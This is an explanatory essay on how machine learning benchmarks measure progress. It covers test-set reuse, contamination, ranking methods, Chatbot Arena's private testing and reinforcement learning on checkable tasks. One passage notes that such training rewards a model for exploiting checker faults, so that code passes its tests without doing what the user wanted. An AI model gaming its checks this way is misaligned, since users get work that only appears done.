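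In ImageNet's later years, the ranking may have become less informative even for its own photographs. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports new labels for those photographs, based on human judgements. Among the less accurate half of the models, scores on the old labels predicted scores on the new ones very well. The relationship was weaker among the best models, some of which matched the new labels more often than the old labels did. By then, a higher score on the old labels could partly mean that a model was better at reproducing their mistakes.

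### Why there was so little overfitting

One proposed explanation is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, this would happen with probability

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂),

which averages 0.62 for these models. The actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

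Testing many similar models is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing many different ones. A thousand copies of one model have only one chance between them of an undeserved high score. Mania and colleagues calculate that, on 50,000 images, the standard bound allows 257,397 models, chosen in advance, to be measured to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. This is a modest gain, because testing four times as many models would widen the standard margin by only about 4%. Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and the models err independently on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million, but real models fit this assumption only roughly.

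I think the similarity between models does more to explain why rankings are stable. When two models agree on 85% of 50,000 images, only the other 7,500 can affect which one scores higher. Chance then typically shifts the measured gap between them by about 0.17 percentage points, compared with about 0.28 if they agreed on only 62% of the images.

Another explanation is that researchers choose their submissions differently from an attacker. The majority-vote attack uses hundreds of submissions that have nothing to do with the questions. A researcher normally trains a model on real data, checks whether it beats the previous best, and drops it if it doesn't. Blum and Hardt observe that anyone who uses the test set only this way is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Recht and colleagues add that ordinary training produces a fairly narrow range of models, because researchers discard any that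 do badly on the training data. Researchers therefore can't choose among all possible lists of answers, as the attacker can.

This is plausible, but researchers use more information than the Ladder would give them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers copy settings and code from earlier successful models, and often start from the trained models themselves. It also mentions past cases in which people deliberately consulted a test set more than their rivals did and won because of it.

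The number of possible answers matters too. A random guess among 1,000 categories is right only once in 1,000 tries, so an attacker learns much less from each score than on a yes-or-no test. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with m classes no attack can gain more than about

max( √(k/(mn)), k/n ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. For 400 submissions on 10,000 items, and ignoring constants as well, √(k/n) is 20 points, while this limit is only about four points with 1,000 classes.

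Finally, researchers may drop methods that fail elsewhere. Hardt describes a common practice of testing new designs on CIFAR-10, where tests are quick, and then trying the promising ones on ImageNet. A design that had only picked up quirks of CIFAR-10 would have failed on ImageNet, and few people outside the laboratory would have heard of it. The evidence for this is thin. Hardt calls it folklore that some of the best ImageNet designs began this way, and none of these studies reports how many designs failed at the second step. If the practice was common, Recht and colleagues mostly tested designs that had already passed both steps, since they relied on models whose code was public.

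Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are true together, and the Kaggle results help show which matter most. Kaggle competitors used a wide range of methods, many contests asked yes-or-no questions, and an entry had to do well on only one dataset. There was still little overfitting, so neither many classes nor a second dataset can be essential. The most important causes seem to be large test sets and competitors who didn't try to attack them. Similarity between models may have helped on Kaggle too, since Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many competitors built their models with the same standard software.

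### Rankings and scores

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Scores do hold up on new data from the same random draw, as on Kaggle. But people rarely use a model on such data, and even a careful attempt to recreate ImageNet changed accuracy by more than ten points.

Claims that a machine has matched people are fragile because they depend on scores. With five guesses per image, the accuracy of the best model that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones. Its 10% error rate on the new images is twice the roughly 5% usually given for a trained human, although that human figure comes from the old images. In a first comparison on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that the new images were harder for the models but not significantly harder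 for people.

A benchmark that only has to rank methods can be cheaper to build. ImageNot ranked the nine designs correctly with unchecked labels, which fits Dorner and Hardt's argument for spending money on more items instead of better labels. The noisy images were worse for training, though. Salaudeen and Hardt found that networks adapted to CIFAR-10 noticeably less well after training on ImageNot's web images than after training on the original ImageNet.

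### When the tasks change

Dehghani and colleagues think rankings are much more fragile than these studies suggest. They argue that a method has to win a "benchmark lottery" before researchers see it as better, because the winner depends heavily on which tasks the field happened to choose.

"The Benchmark Lottery" took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and recalculated the average for different selections of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three. On VTAB, a set of 19 vision tasks, the paper compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was about 0.60, which means that roughly one pair of models in five changed places. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

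On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks listed. It won by being fairly good at all of them, but someone who cared about only one task would have done better with another model.

The choice of tasks can also favour one type of model from the start. Most GLUE tasks require a model to judge how two pieces of text relate. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits transformers, the type of network behind BERT, because they can compare the words of both texts directly. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs.

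These results are compatible with the replications, because the studies varied different things. Recht and colleagues changed the photographs but kept the task, and even in ImageNot a network still has to name what is in a picture, whereas Dehghani and colleagues changed the task itself. Many of their SuperGLUE models were also variants of one basic design, and models with similar scores swap ranks more easily than models as far apart as AlexNet and its successors of ten years later. Dehghani and colleagues do not dispute the evidence that overfitting from reuse has been less serious than theory suggested, but they still want researchers to ask how often others have used a test set before they trust a result on it.

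A ranking therefore seems fairly safe to apply to new data for a similar task, at least when the gaps between methods are large. It is much less safe to apply to a different task or to treat as a ranking of general ability. Dehghani and colleagues also cite Arora and Zhang's warning that such checks are not always possible. Nobody can collect a second test set of events that are very rare or happen only once.

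## How much of the progress came from benchmarks

People who credit benchmarks with machine learning's progress may mean that benchmarks recorded it, that researchers used them to choose better methods, or that they caused progress that would not otherwise have happened. Stable rankings show that benchmark scores measured something real, but they don't show that the field would have advanced more slowly without benchmarks.

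The rebuilt test sets and Kaggle's private scores are good evidence that benchmarks recorded progress. Researchers also clearly used benchmarks to choose methods, in speech in 1988 and in vision in 2012, although the same habit had earlier led them away from neural networks. Showing that benchmarks caused progress is much harder, because there is a strong rival explanation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three drivers of progress in the most advanced AI: computing power, better algorithms and data. It does not list benchmarks, so any contribution they made must have come through one of these three. Koch and Peterson credit the rise of neural networks mainly to data and computing power, not to any major intellectual advance. The timing is consistent with this, because speech researchers had used common tests since 1987. The tests alone therefore can't explain why neural networks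 took off in 2012, though they may have been necessary for it.

### Dividing the gains in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. They collected the scores of about 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on three long-used benchmarks of English text. The scores give each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Ho and colleagues then fitted an equation of this form:

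loss = A·e^(−at) / N^α + B·e^(−bt) / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, t is the publication date in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The two terms in t capture whatever makes a newer model better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. These improvements include cleaner text, so "algorithms" is a loose label for them.

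By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues put the total efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. They also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, scale accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

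The main difficulty is that developers introduced new algorithms and bigger models at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects cleanly. The equation also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

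In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with and without the main improvements of the period. They also compared them with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as both got more compute. Extrapolating to the compute in use by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since Epoch AI estimates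 that the LSTM experiments used under 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in use by 2023.

If this is right, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the transformer would have helped much less without the compute, as would the compute if it had been used to train LSTMs. The rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers whose efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to a standard transformer.

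Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of data from that of model design. They combined each year's publicly known training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two factors. Patel and Han warn that this undervalues model research, much of which made very large training runs possible.

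The annual gains in efficiency from these studies are far apart:

| Source | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | depends on the extrapolation |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

These estimates measure somewhat different things, and Patel and Han's range is narrow because their experiment was small and controlled, not because there is more certainty about the largest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) pools scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's capability, and its main method gives 6× a year. Anson Ho's own best guess is about 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. In October 2026, Tadepalli found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

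All these studies use benchmarks to decide whether two models are equally good, and the choice of benchmark affects the answer. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on a text collection rich in patents, legal opinions and computer code did worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the test questions resembled web pages. A programming test might have reversed that result. Ho adds that benchmarks now saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. So researchers need benchmarks even to argue that compute mattered most. This supports the claim that benchmarks recorded progress, but it is little evidence of whether they caused it.

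### Finding out that scale works

Even if most of the progress came from compute, benchmarks might have caused it indirectly by showing people where to spend money. The 2012 ImageNet result gave researchers, and the companies that later paid for bigger networks, trustworthy evidence that compute was worth buying.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make this more plausible, because the benefits of scale are easy to miss in small tests. They found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. A laboratory that tried new designs only on tiny models could have underestimated the transformer, or discarded a design that overtakes its rivals only at larger sizes. A public benchmark lets people see how a design performs when somebody else tries it at a larger size.

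However, researchers can discover that scale works without a contest. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 ran their own experiments to measure how loss falls as model size and the amount of training text increase. They needed held-out text and a metric, but no rival teams or neutral referee. The 2020 work recommended too little training text, partly because its models were small, and the 2022 work corrected this. Companies with enough chips could probably have learned the value of scale without ImageNet, though perhaps some years later and with more trouble convincing others.

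### Protein structure

Biologists have run a common task for longer than most machine learning benchmarks have existed. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the shape from the sequence. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did much worse in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some groups may have already known the structures they claimed to predict.

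In 1994 John Moult and others therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has yet published, and teams predict the shapes. The assessors who compare the predictions with the experimental results don't know which team made which. Since the third round, they have used a metric called GDT-TS. It lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of matching carbon atoms, P, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

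GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A score of about 20 is little better than random, one of about 50 means the overall shape is right, and one above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

CASP had shared data, hidden answers, a metric, regular rounds and unusually careful referees, yet progress was slow between the fifth round, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016. Lupas and colleagues write that overall progress largely stopped in those years. That is a little strong, since *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the organisers' report on the 2006 round, describes modest changes from one round to the next with a few notable advances. In 2006, for example, predictors improved on the best available template by more than 10% in seven cases, compared with four in the previous round and none in the one before. Still, fourteen slow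 years show that a well-run common task does not guarantee rapid progress.

The idea that ended this period was as old as CASP. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related species, they are probably in contact. Researchers couldn't separate direct contacts from indirect links until better statistical methods appeared around 2010, and in 2017 neural networks improved the predictions further. In 2018 the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, a newcomer, came first. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4. One assessor said DeepMind was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". To find out, Lupas's group took a protein whose structure the group had failed to work out for almost a decade, and used AlphaFold2's prediction to interpret their measurements of it. This worked,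 and the prediction couldn't have been copied because no one had solved the structure before.

CASP made that result credible almost immediately. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that researchers first demonstrated many of the advances of the previous two decades at CASP. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold's developers as the first for benchmark-driven research. But DeepMind also depended on databases of sequences and structures that had taken decades and billions of dollars of public money to build, and on attention, a technique from language processing.

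Results from different parts of CASP also suggest that the available data limited progress. In its call for proteins for the 2026 round, CASP reports that neural networks predict most single proteins well, but that for RNA and DNA they are usually no better than older methods. Both kinds of method fail badly when there are no known related structures to learn from. The organisers and much of the procedure are the same, so the contest itself can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because CASP has tested RNA for far fewer years than proteins.

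### Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which began in 2004, gives researchers brain scans, test results and other data from volunteers it follows for years. For a long time it had no agreed metric and no regular comparison of methods, and Liberman thinks the field missed progress as a result. The problem was worse in research on detecting the disease from speech. According to the ADReSS Challenge paper, *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, researchers had used different and often unbalanced sets of recordings, which made their results hard to compare.

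In 2017 a challenge called TADPOLE added what ADNI had lacked, a shared prediction task with hidden answers. Thirty-three teams used ADNI's data to forecast 219 people's diagnoses, scores on a cognitive test, and volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain that expand as tissue is lost. The forecasts were monthly and covered five years. The organisers checked them against data from the volunteers' next visits, which had not yet happened when the teams made their predictions.

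The organisers, Marinescu and colleagues, reported the first results in 2020. The best of the 92 methods clearly beat simple baselines at predicting diagnosis and ventricle volume, but none predicted the cognitive score significantly better than random guessing. This supports part of Liberman's case, because a single round showed researchers which outcomes they could forecast. It doesn't show that an earlier contest would have led to better forecasts, let alone treatments. One round also gives researchers little chance to improve by trial and error, and they can't run further rounds much faster because each test requires waiting a year or more for patients to change.

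### Data, code and challenges together

Donoho later proposed a broader theory in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which a journal published with responses in 2024. He argues that fields speed up when they combine data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges, and that all three are needed. Together they produce what he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers anywhere can rerun and build on one another's work almost immediately. He sees this as an achievement of data science in many disciplines, not just machine learning.

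ADNI fits the theory, since it shared data for years without a challenge. AlphaFold2 fits less well, because DeepMind evidently made a very large advance without sharing its code first. When Lupas and colleagues wrote about AlphaFold2 in 2021, they had to piece together its method from a conference talk because DeepMind had not yet published the details. Donoho could reply that his theory concerns how fast a whole field moves, and other groups could build on AlphaFold2 properly only after its release.

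Sixteen responses appeared with Donoho's article. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, mostly agrees with Donoho and adds that writing software for strangers to use forces researchers to be more careful than publishing a paper does. His colleague Jessica Hullman also thinks that held-out data and common tasks have helped, but she suggests another possible cause of the progress, which is that researchers can often train a model directly on whatever metric they want to improve. She finds it hard to tell how much of the apparent success is overfitting to standard benchmarks. She had just seen a chart showing that models' guaranteed resistance to hostile inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years, despite standard datasets for measuring it.

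A reader of Gelman's post objected that Donoho underestimates the incentives against sharing. Privacy rules restrict medical data, and companies keep code secret when they expect to profit from it. Even on Kaggle, some organisers hide what the variables mean, so competitors can improve a score without learning anything about the subject.

In the title of another response, Keyon Vafa asks whether causal inference is compatible with frictionless reproducibility. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so that answer can't be held back as test data. The same difficulty applies to measuring the effect of benchmarks on machine learning.

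### What the cases can show

Fields did not adopt the common task framework at random. Organisers tend to choose problems with checkable answers, and sponsors often pay for data and research as well as the contest. These factors could speed up a field even if the contest had no effect. Comparing a field before and after adoption avoids some of these differences, but computers also got faster over the same period.

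A common task is not enough for rapid progress, since CASP had one during its slow years, and it is not always necessary, since the Harpy speech system succeeded without common recordings. We cannot tell from these cases how many years benchmarks saved, or whether they saved any in a particular field.

Common tasks seem to make other resources more productive. When better data, methods and computers became available, public tests helped researchers notice what worked and persuade others to adopt it. When something essential was missing, as in protein prediction before 2010, the tests mostly showed how little results were improving. The framework will therefore probably help alignment researchers most where they already have promising methods and need to find out which are best.

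## What language models changed about benchmarks

Entrants in the ImageNet contest could all train on the same 1.2 million pictures, and their systems had one task. Under those conditions, researchers could reuse a test for years and still rank methods correctly. The companies that build language models each choose their own training text, mostly keep it secret, and offer one model for thousands of tasks. They still compete on benchmarks, but their scores depend on several things that the older contests kept fixed, including the training data.

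### Training data that nobody controls

Language models learn from web text, and researchers publish benchmarks on the web. A model may therefore have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, before the test. Researchers call this contamination. Contamination violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for trusting a score, which is that the test data must be independent of the system.

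Developers look for contamination by comparing their training data with the test questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a search through 6,072,160 examples from 309 sources. It also reports that the developers of Tulu 3, a model with published training data, leave out any training dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of their tests. Outsiders can't run such a search on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release their training data.

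A developer can also prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the training text, and others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark questions, and kept only the best-matching 10% of the text.

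Even a few training examples of a benchmark task may raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that the fine-tuning data of the model Vicuna contained 33 examples of one benchmark task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna did 10.6% better on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built from. Alpaca, which was also built from LLaMA but had no such examples, did 3.1% better than LLaMA. Vicuna and Alpaca differ in other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole gap between them.

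To measure the effect more widely, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on two popular benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has mathematics problems that take several steps. They fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

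They then gave every model the same further training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems, before testing them again. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

Contamination could also have produced the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually take the option a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The newer models had no lead in that format, but they were well ahead when the same questions appeared with four lettered options, as in MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared without the lettered options. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in either format, so the newer models seem mainly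 to have become better at multiple choice.

Equal preparation also changed the rankings. The average model moved 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved 21. Models' apparent improvement since November 2023 at a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Some of the efficiency gains that researchers attribute to better algorithms could therefore come from test preparation, at least where they measure efficiency with question-answering benchmarks.

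Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. Their analogy is the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The remedy needs plenty of suitable training data and extra computation, and it works less well for reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the same model can perform very differently depending on which set of reasoning problems it is trained on, so the evaluator's choice of data could determine which model ranks first. For specialised tasks such as clinical decisions, experts would have to write the training data. The paper proposes a way to prepare models without a separate training set.

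Equal preparation also shows how good a model could become at a task, which a company needs to know if it plans to train the model further. Someone who will use the model as it comes may reasonably prefer the original score.

### Combining many tests into one ranking

A speech recogniser needed only one score, but a language model may have a different score on each of fifty tests. Averaging them gives more weight to tests on which models' scores vary widely, even if those tests are no more important than the others.

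Suppose model A scores 80% and 60% on two sets of yes-or-no questions, and model B scores 70% and 68%. A has the higher average, 70% to 69%. Now replace half the answers in the first set's answer key with coin flips. A's expected score on that set drops to 65% and B's to 60%. A is still better on the first set and B on the second, but B now has the higher average, 64% to 62.5%.

An alternative is to ignore the size of the scores and use only the order of the models on each test. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 then applies. With at least three tests and three models, no way of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

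- No single test decides the overall order by itself.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Benchmarks fail the third condition when they rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each model wins. In this example, models A and B take five tests, and then a weaker model, C, joins them.

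| Tests | Order without C | Order with C |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests | A, B | A, B, C |
| Two tests | B, A | B, C, A |
| Total wins | A 3, B 2 | B 7, A 6, C 2 |

Adding C does not change how A and B compare on any test. C loses to B on every test and to A on most of them, but it beats A on the two tests where A does badly. B therefore gains more wins than A from the addition of C and takes first place.

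Zhang and Hardt showed that this can happen with HELM, a widely used collection of language model tests, where adding weaker models reordered the leading ones. Across 18 benchmarks, they found that the more a benchmark's tests differed in how they ranked models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its overall ranking. An organiser can make a ranking very stable by choosing tests that all measure the same thing, but the extra tests then add little information.

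The theorem rules out only methods meant to work for every conceivable set of rankings, so it may not apply to a particular benchmark. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, argue that the impossibility often comes from pathological examples, and look for conditions under which a benchmark can avoid it. An organiser can check whether a benchmark's tests meet such conditions, but must still decide which tests matter, the difficulty that Dehghani and colleagues called the benchmark lottery.

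### How many tests a cheat would need

The method of combining scores also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on for a given model to rank first. They assumed that training on a task's test questions gives the model a perfect score on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged.

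The best way to raise an average score is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. A model whose average across MMLU's 57 subjects is ten points behind the leader's needs 570 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 50% on its weakest subjects, perfect scores on twelve of them are enough. Win rates are harder to manipulate, because a model that already beats nearly every other model on a task gains little from a perfect score.

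Gordienko and colleagues repeated the calculation for every model on two leaderboards. The MMLU leaderboard had 22 models, and the leaderboard for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, had 4,507. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model. "Pairwise majority" means the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

| Ranking method | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
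|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The median model may be far from first place, and a developer with a stronger model would need to train on fewer subjects to get there. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to put 14% of the models in first place when ranked by average score, and 5% when ranked by win rate, but with only 22 models, these percentages represent three models and one model. Assuming perfect scores also makes cheating look more effective, since leaked questions may help only partly and can make a model worse at other things.

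No ranking method is best in every respect. Win rates are the hardest to rig in this analysis, but adding a weak model can change how they rank the others. HELM's organisers switched a newer version of their benchmark to average scores in 2025, partly for that reason. Pairwise majority avoids this problem, but it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No such cycle occurred at the top of either leaderboard.

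### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that started in 2023, avoids fixed questions altogether. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a method that also serves for ranking sports players. If two models have scores a and b, the first should win a vote with probability

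1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 38 points, for example, means winning about 55% of the time. New questions arrive every day, so nobody can memorise them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could also test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

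The highest of several scores reflects luck as well as quality. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a typical error would be about ten. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

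Companies with many entries also see more of the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

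The site's operators reject the paper's conclusions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company may test several versions, and that the bias from picking the best one soon disappears as new votes come in. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying it is good if testing helps companies satisfy "millions of people's preferences". New votes should gradually remove the part of a score that was due to luck, but they can't remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to the people who vote. Whether such tailoring is good depends on how far their votes reflect what other users need.

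In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the downloadable version. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, had a policy requiring companies to confirm in writing that a model tested before release was identical to the one they would release.

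### The score as a training signal

Developers now also use scores to train models, through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a math question with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. A checker scores each attempt, and training then makes the successful ones more likely.

In a common version of the method, the program compares each attempt's mark with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

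Such training can produce very large gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the training raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Once a benchmark has tasks and an automatic checker, developers can write similar tasks and train on them, which weakens the separation between training and testing. They then have to show that the new tasks aren't too similar to the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. A check like this can rule out copying, but a model may still have been trained on one kind of task much more than its rivals have.

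Wei's verifier's law predicts fast progress on tasks like these, and the prediction has held up well. The same training also rewards the model for exploiting any fault in the checker. If a program passes its tests without doing what the user wanted, the model still gets full marks and becomes more likely to write such programs.

### Benchmarks that last for months

Developers who train this way can use up a benchmark quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a benchmark of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by experiment. At the time, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*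 (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

The benchmark went from almost impossible to nearly solved in eight months. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. A ranking that uses each company's preferred setup could differ from one that uses a common setup, and it isn't obvious which is fairer. Users will often have the company's adapted software, but a common setup makes it easier to tell how much of the result is due to the model.

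Rapid saturation is partly a sign of success, since the models learned to solve puzzles they had failed to solve in March. But it leaves researchers little time to check whether better scores carry over to other data, which they had time to do with ImageNet.

### Scores and real work

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough for measuring research progress. People choosing a model for a product or advising on policy often found them inadequate for those decisions. They could reject a model for a low score, but a high score wasn't enough to decide whether to use it, so some of them built their own tests.

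Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Astra and Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks, which were graded by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

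These tasks came from one small organisation, which also set the standard and did the grading. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Even so, models that benchmarks had rated about equal differed by 17 points, which is a good reason for employers to run their own trials.

Unreliability may explain part of the gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly different version of a question. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures probably overstate how often models make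 such mistakes in ordinary use.

A benchmark of separate questions doesn't show how much small error rates matter in a longer job. If mistakes are independent, a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. People notice and correct many of their mistakes, so a model's ability to correct its own may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

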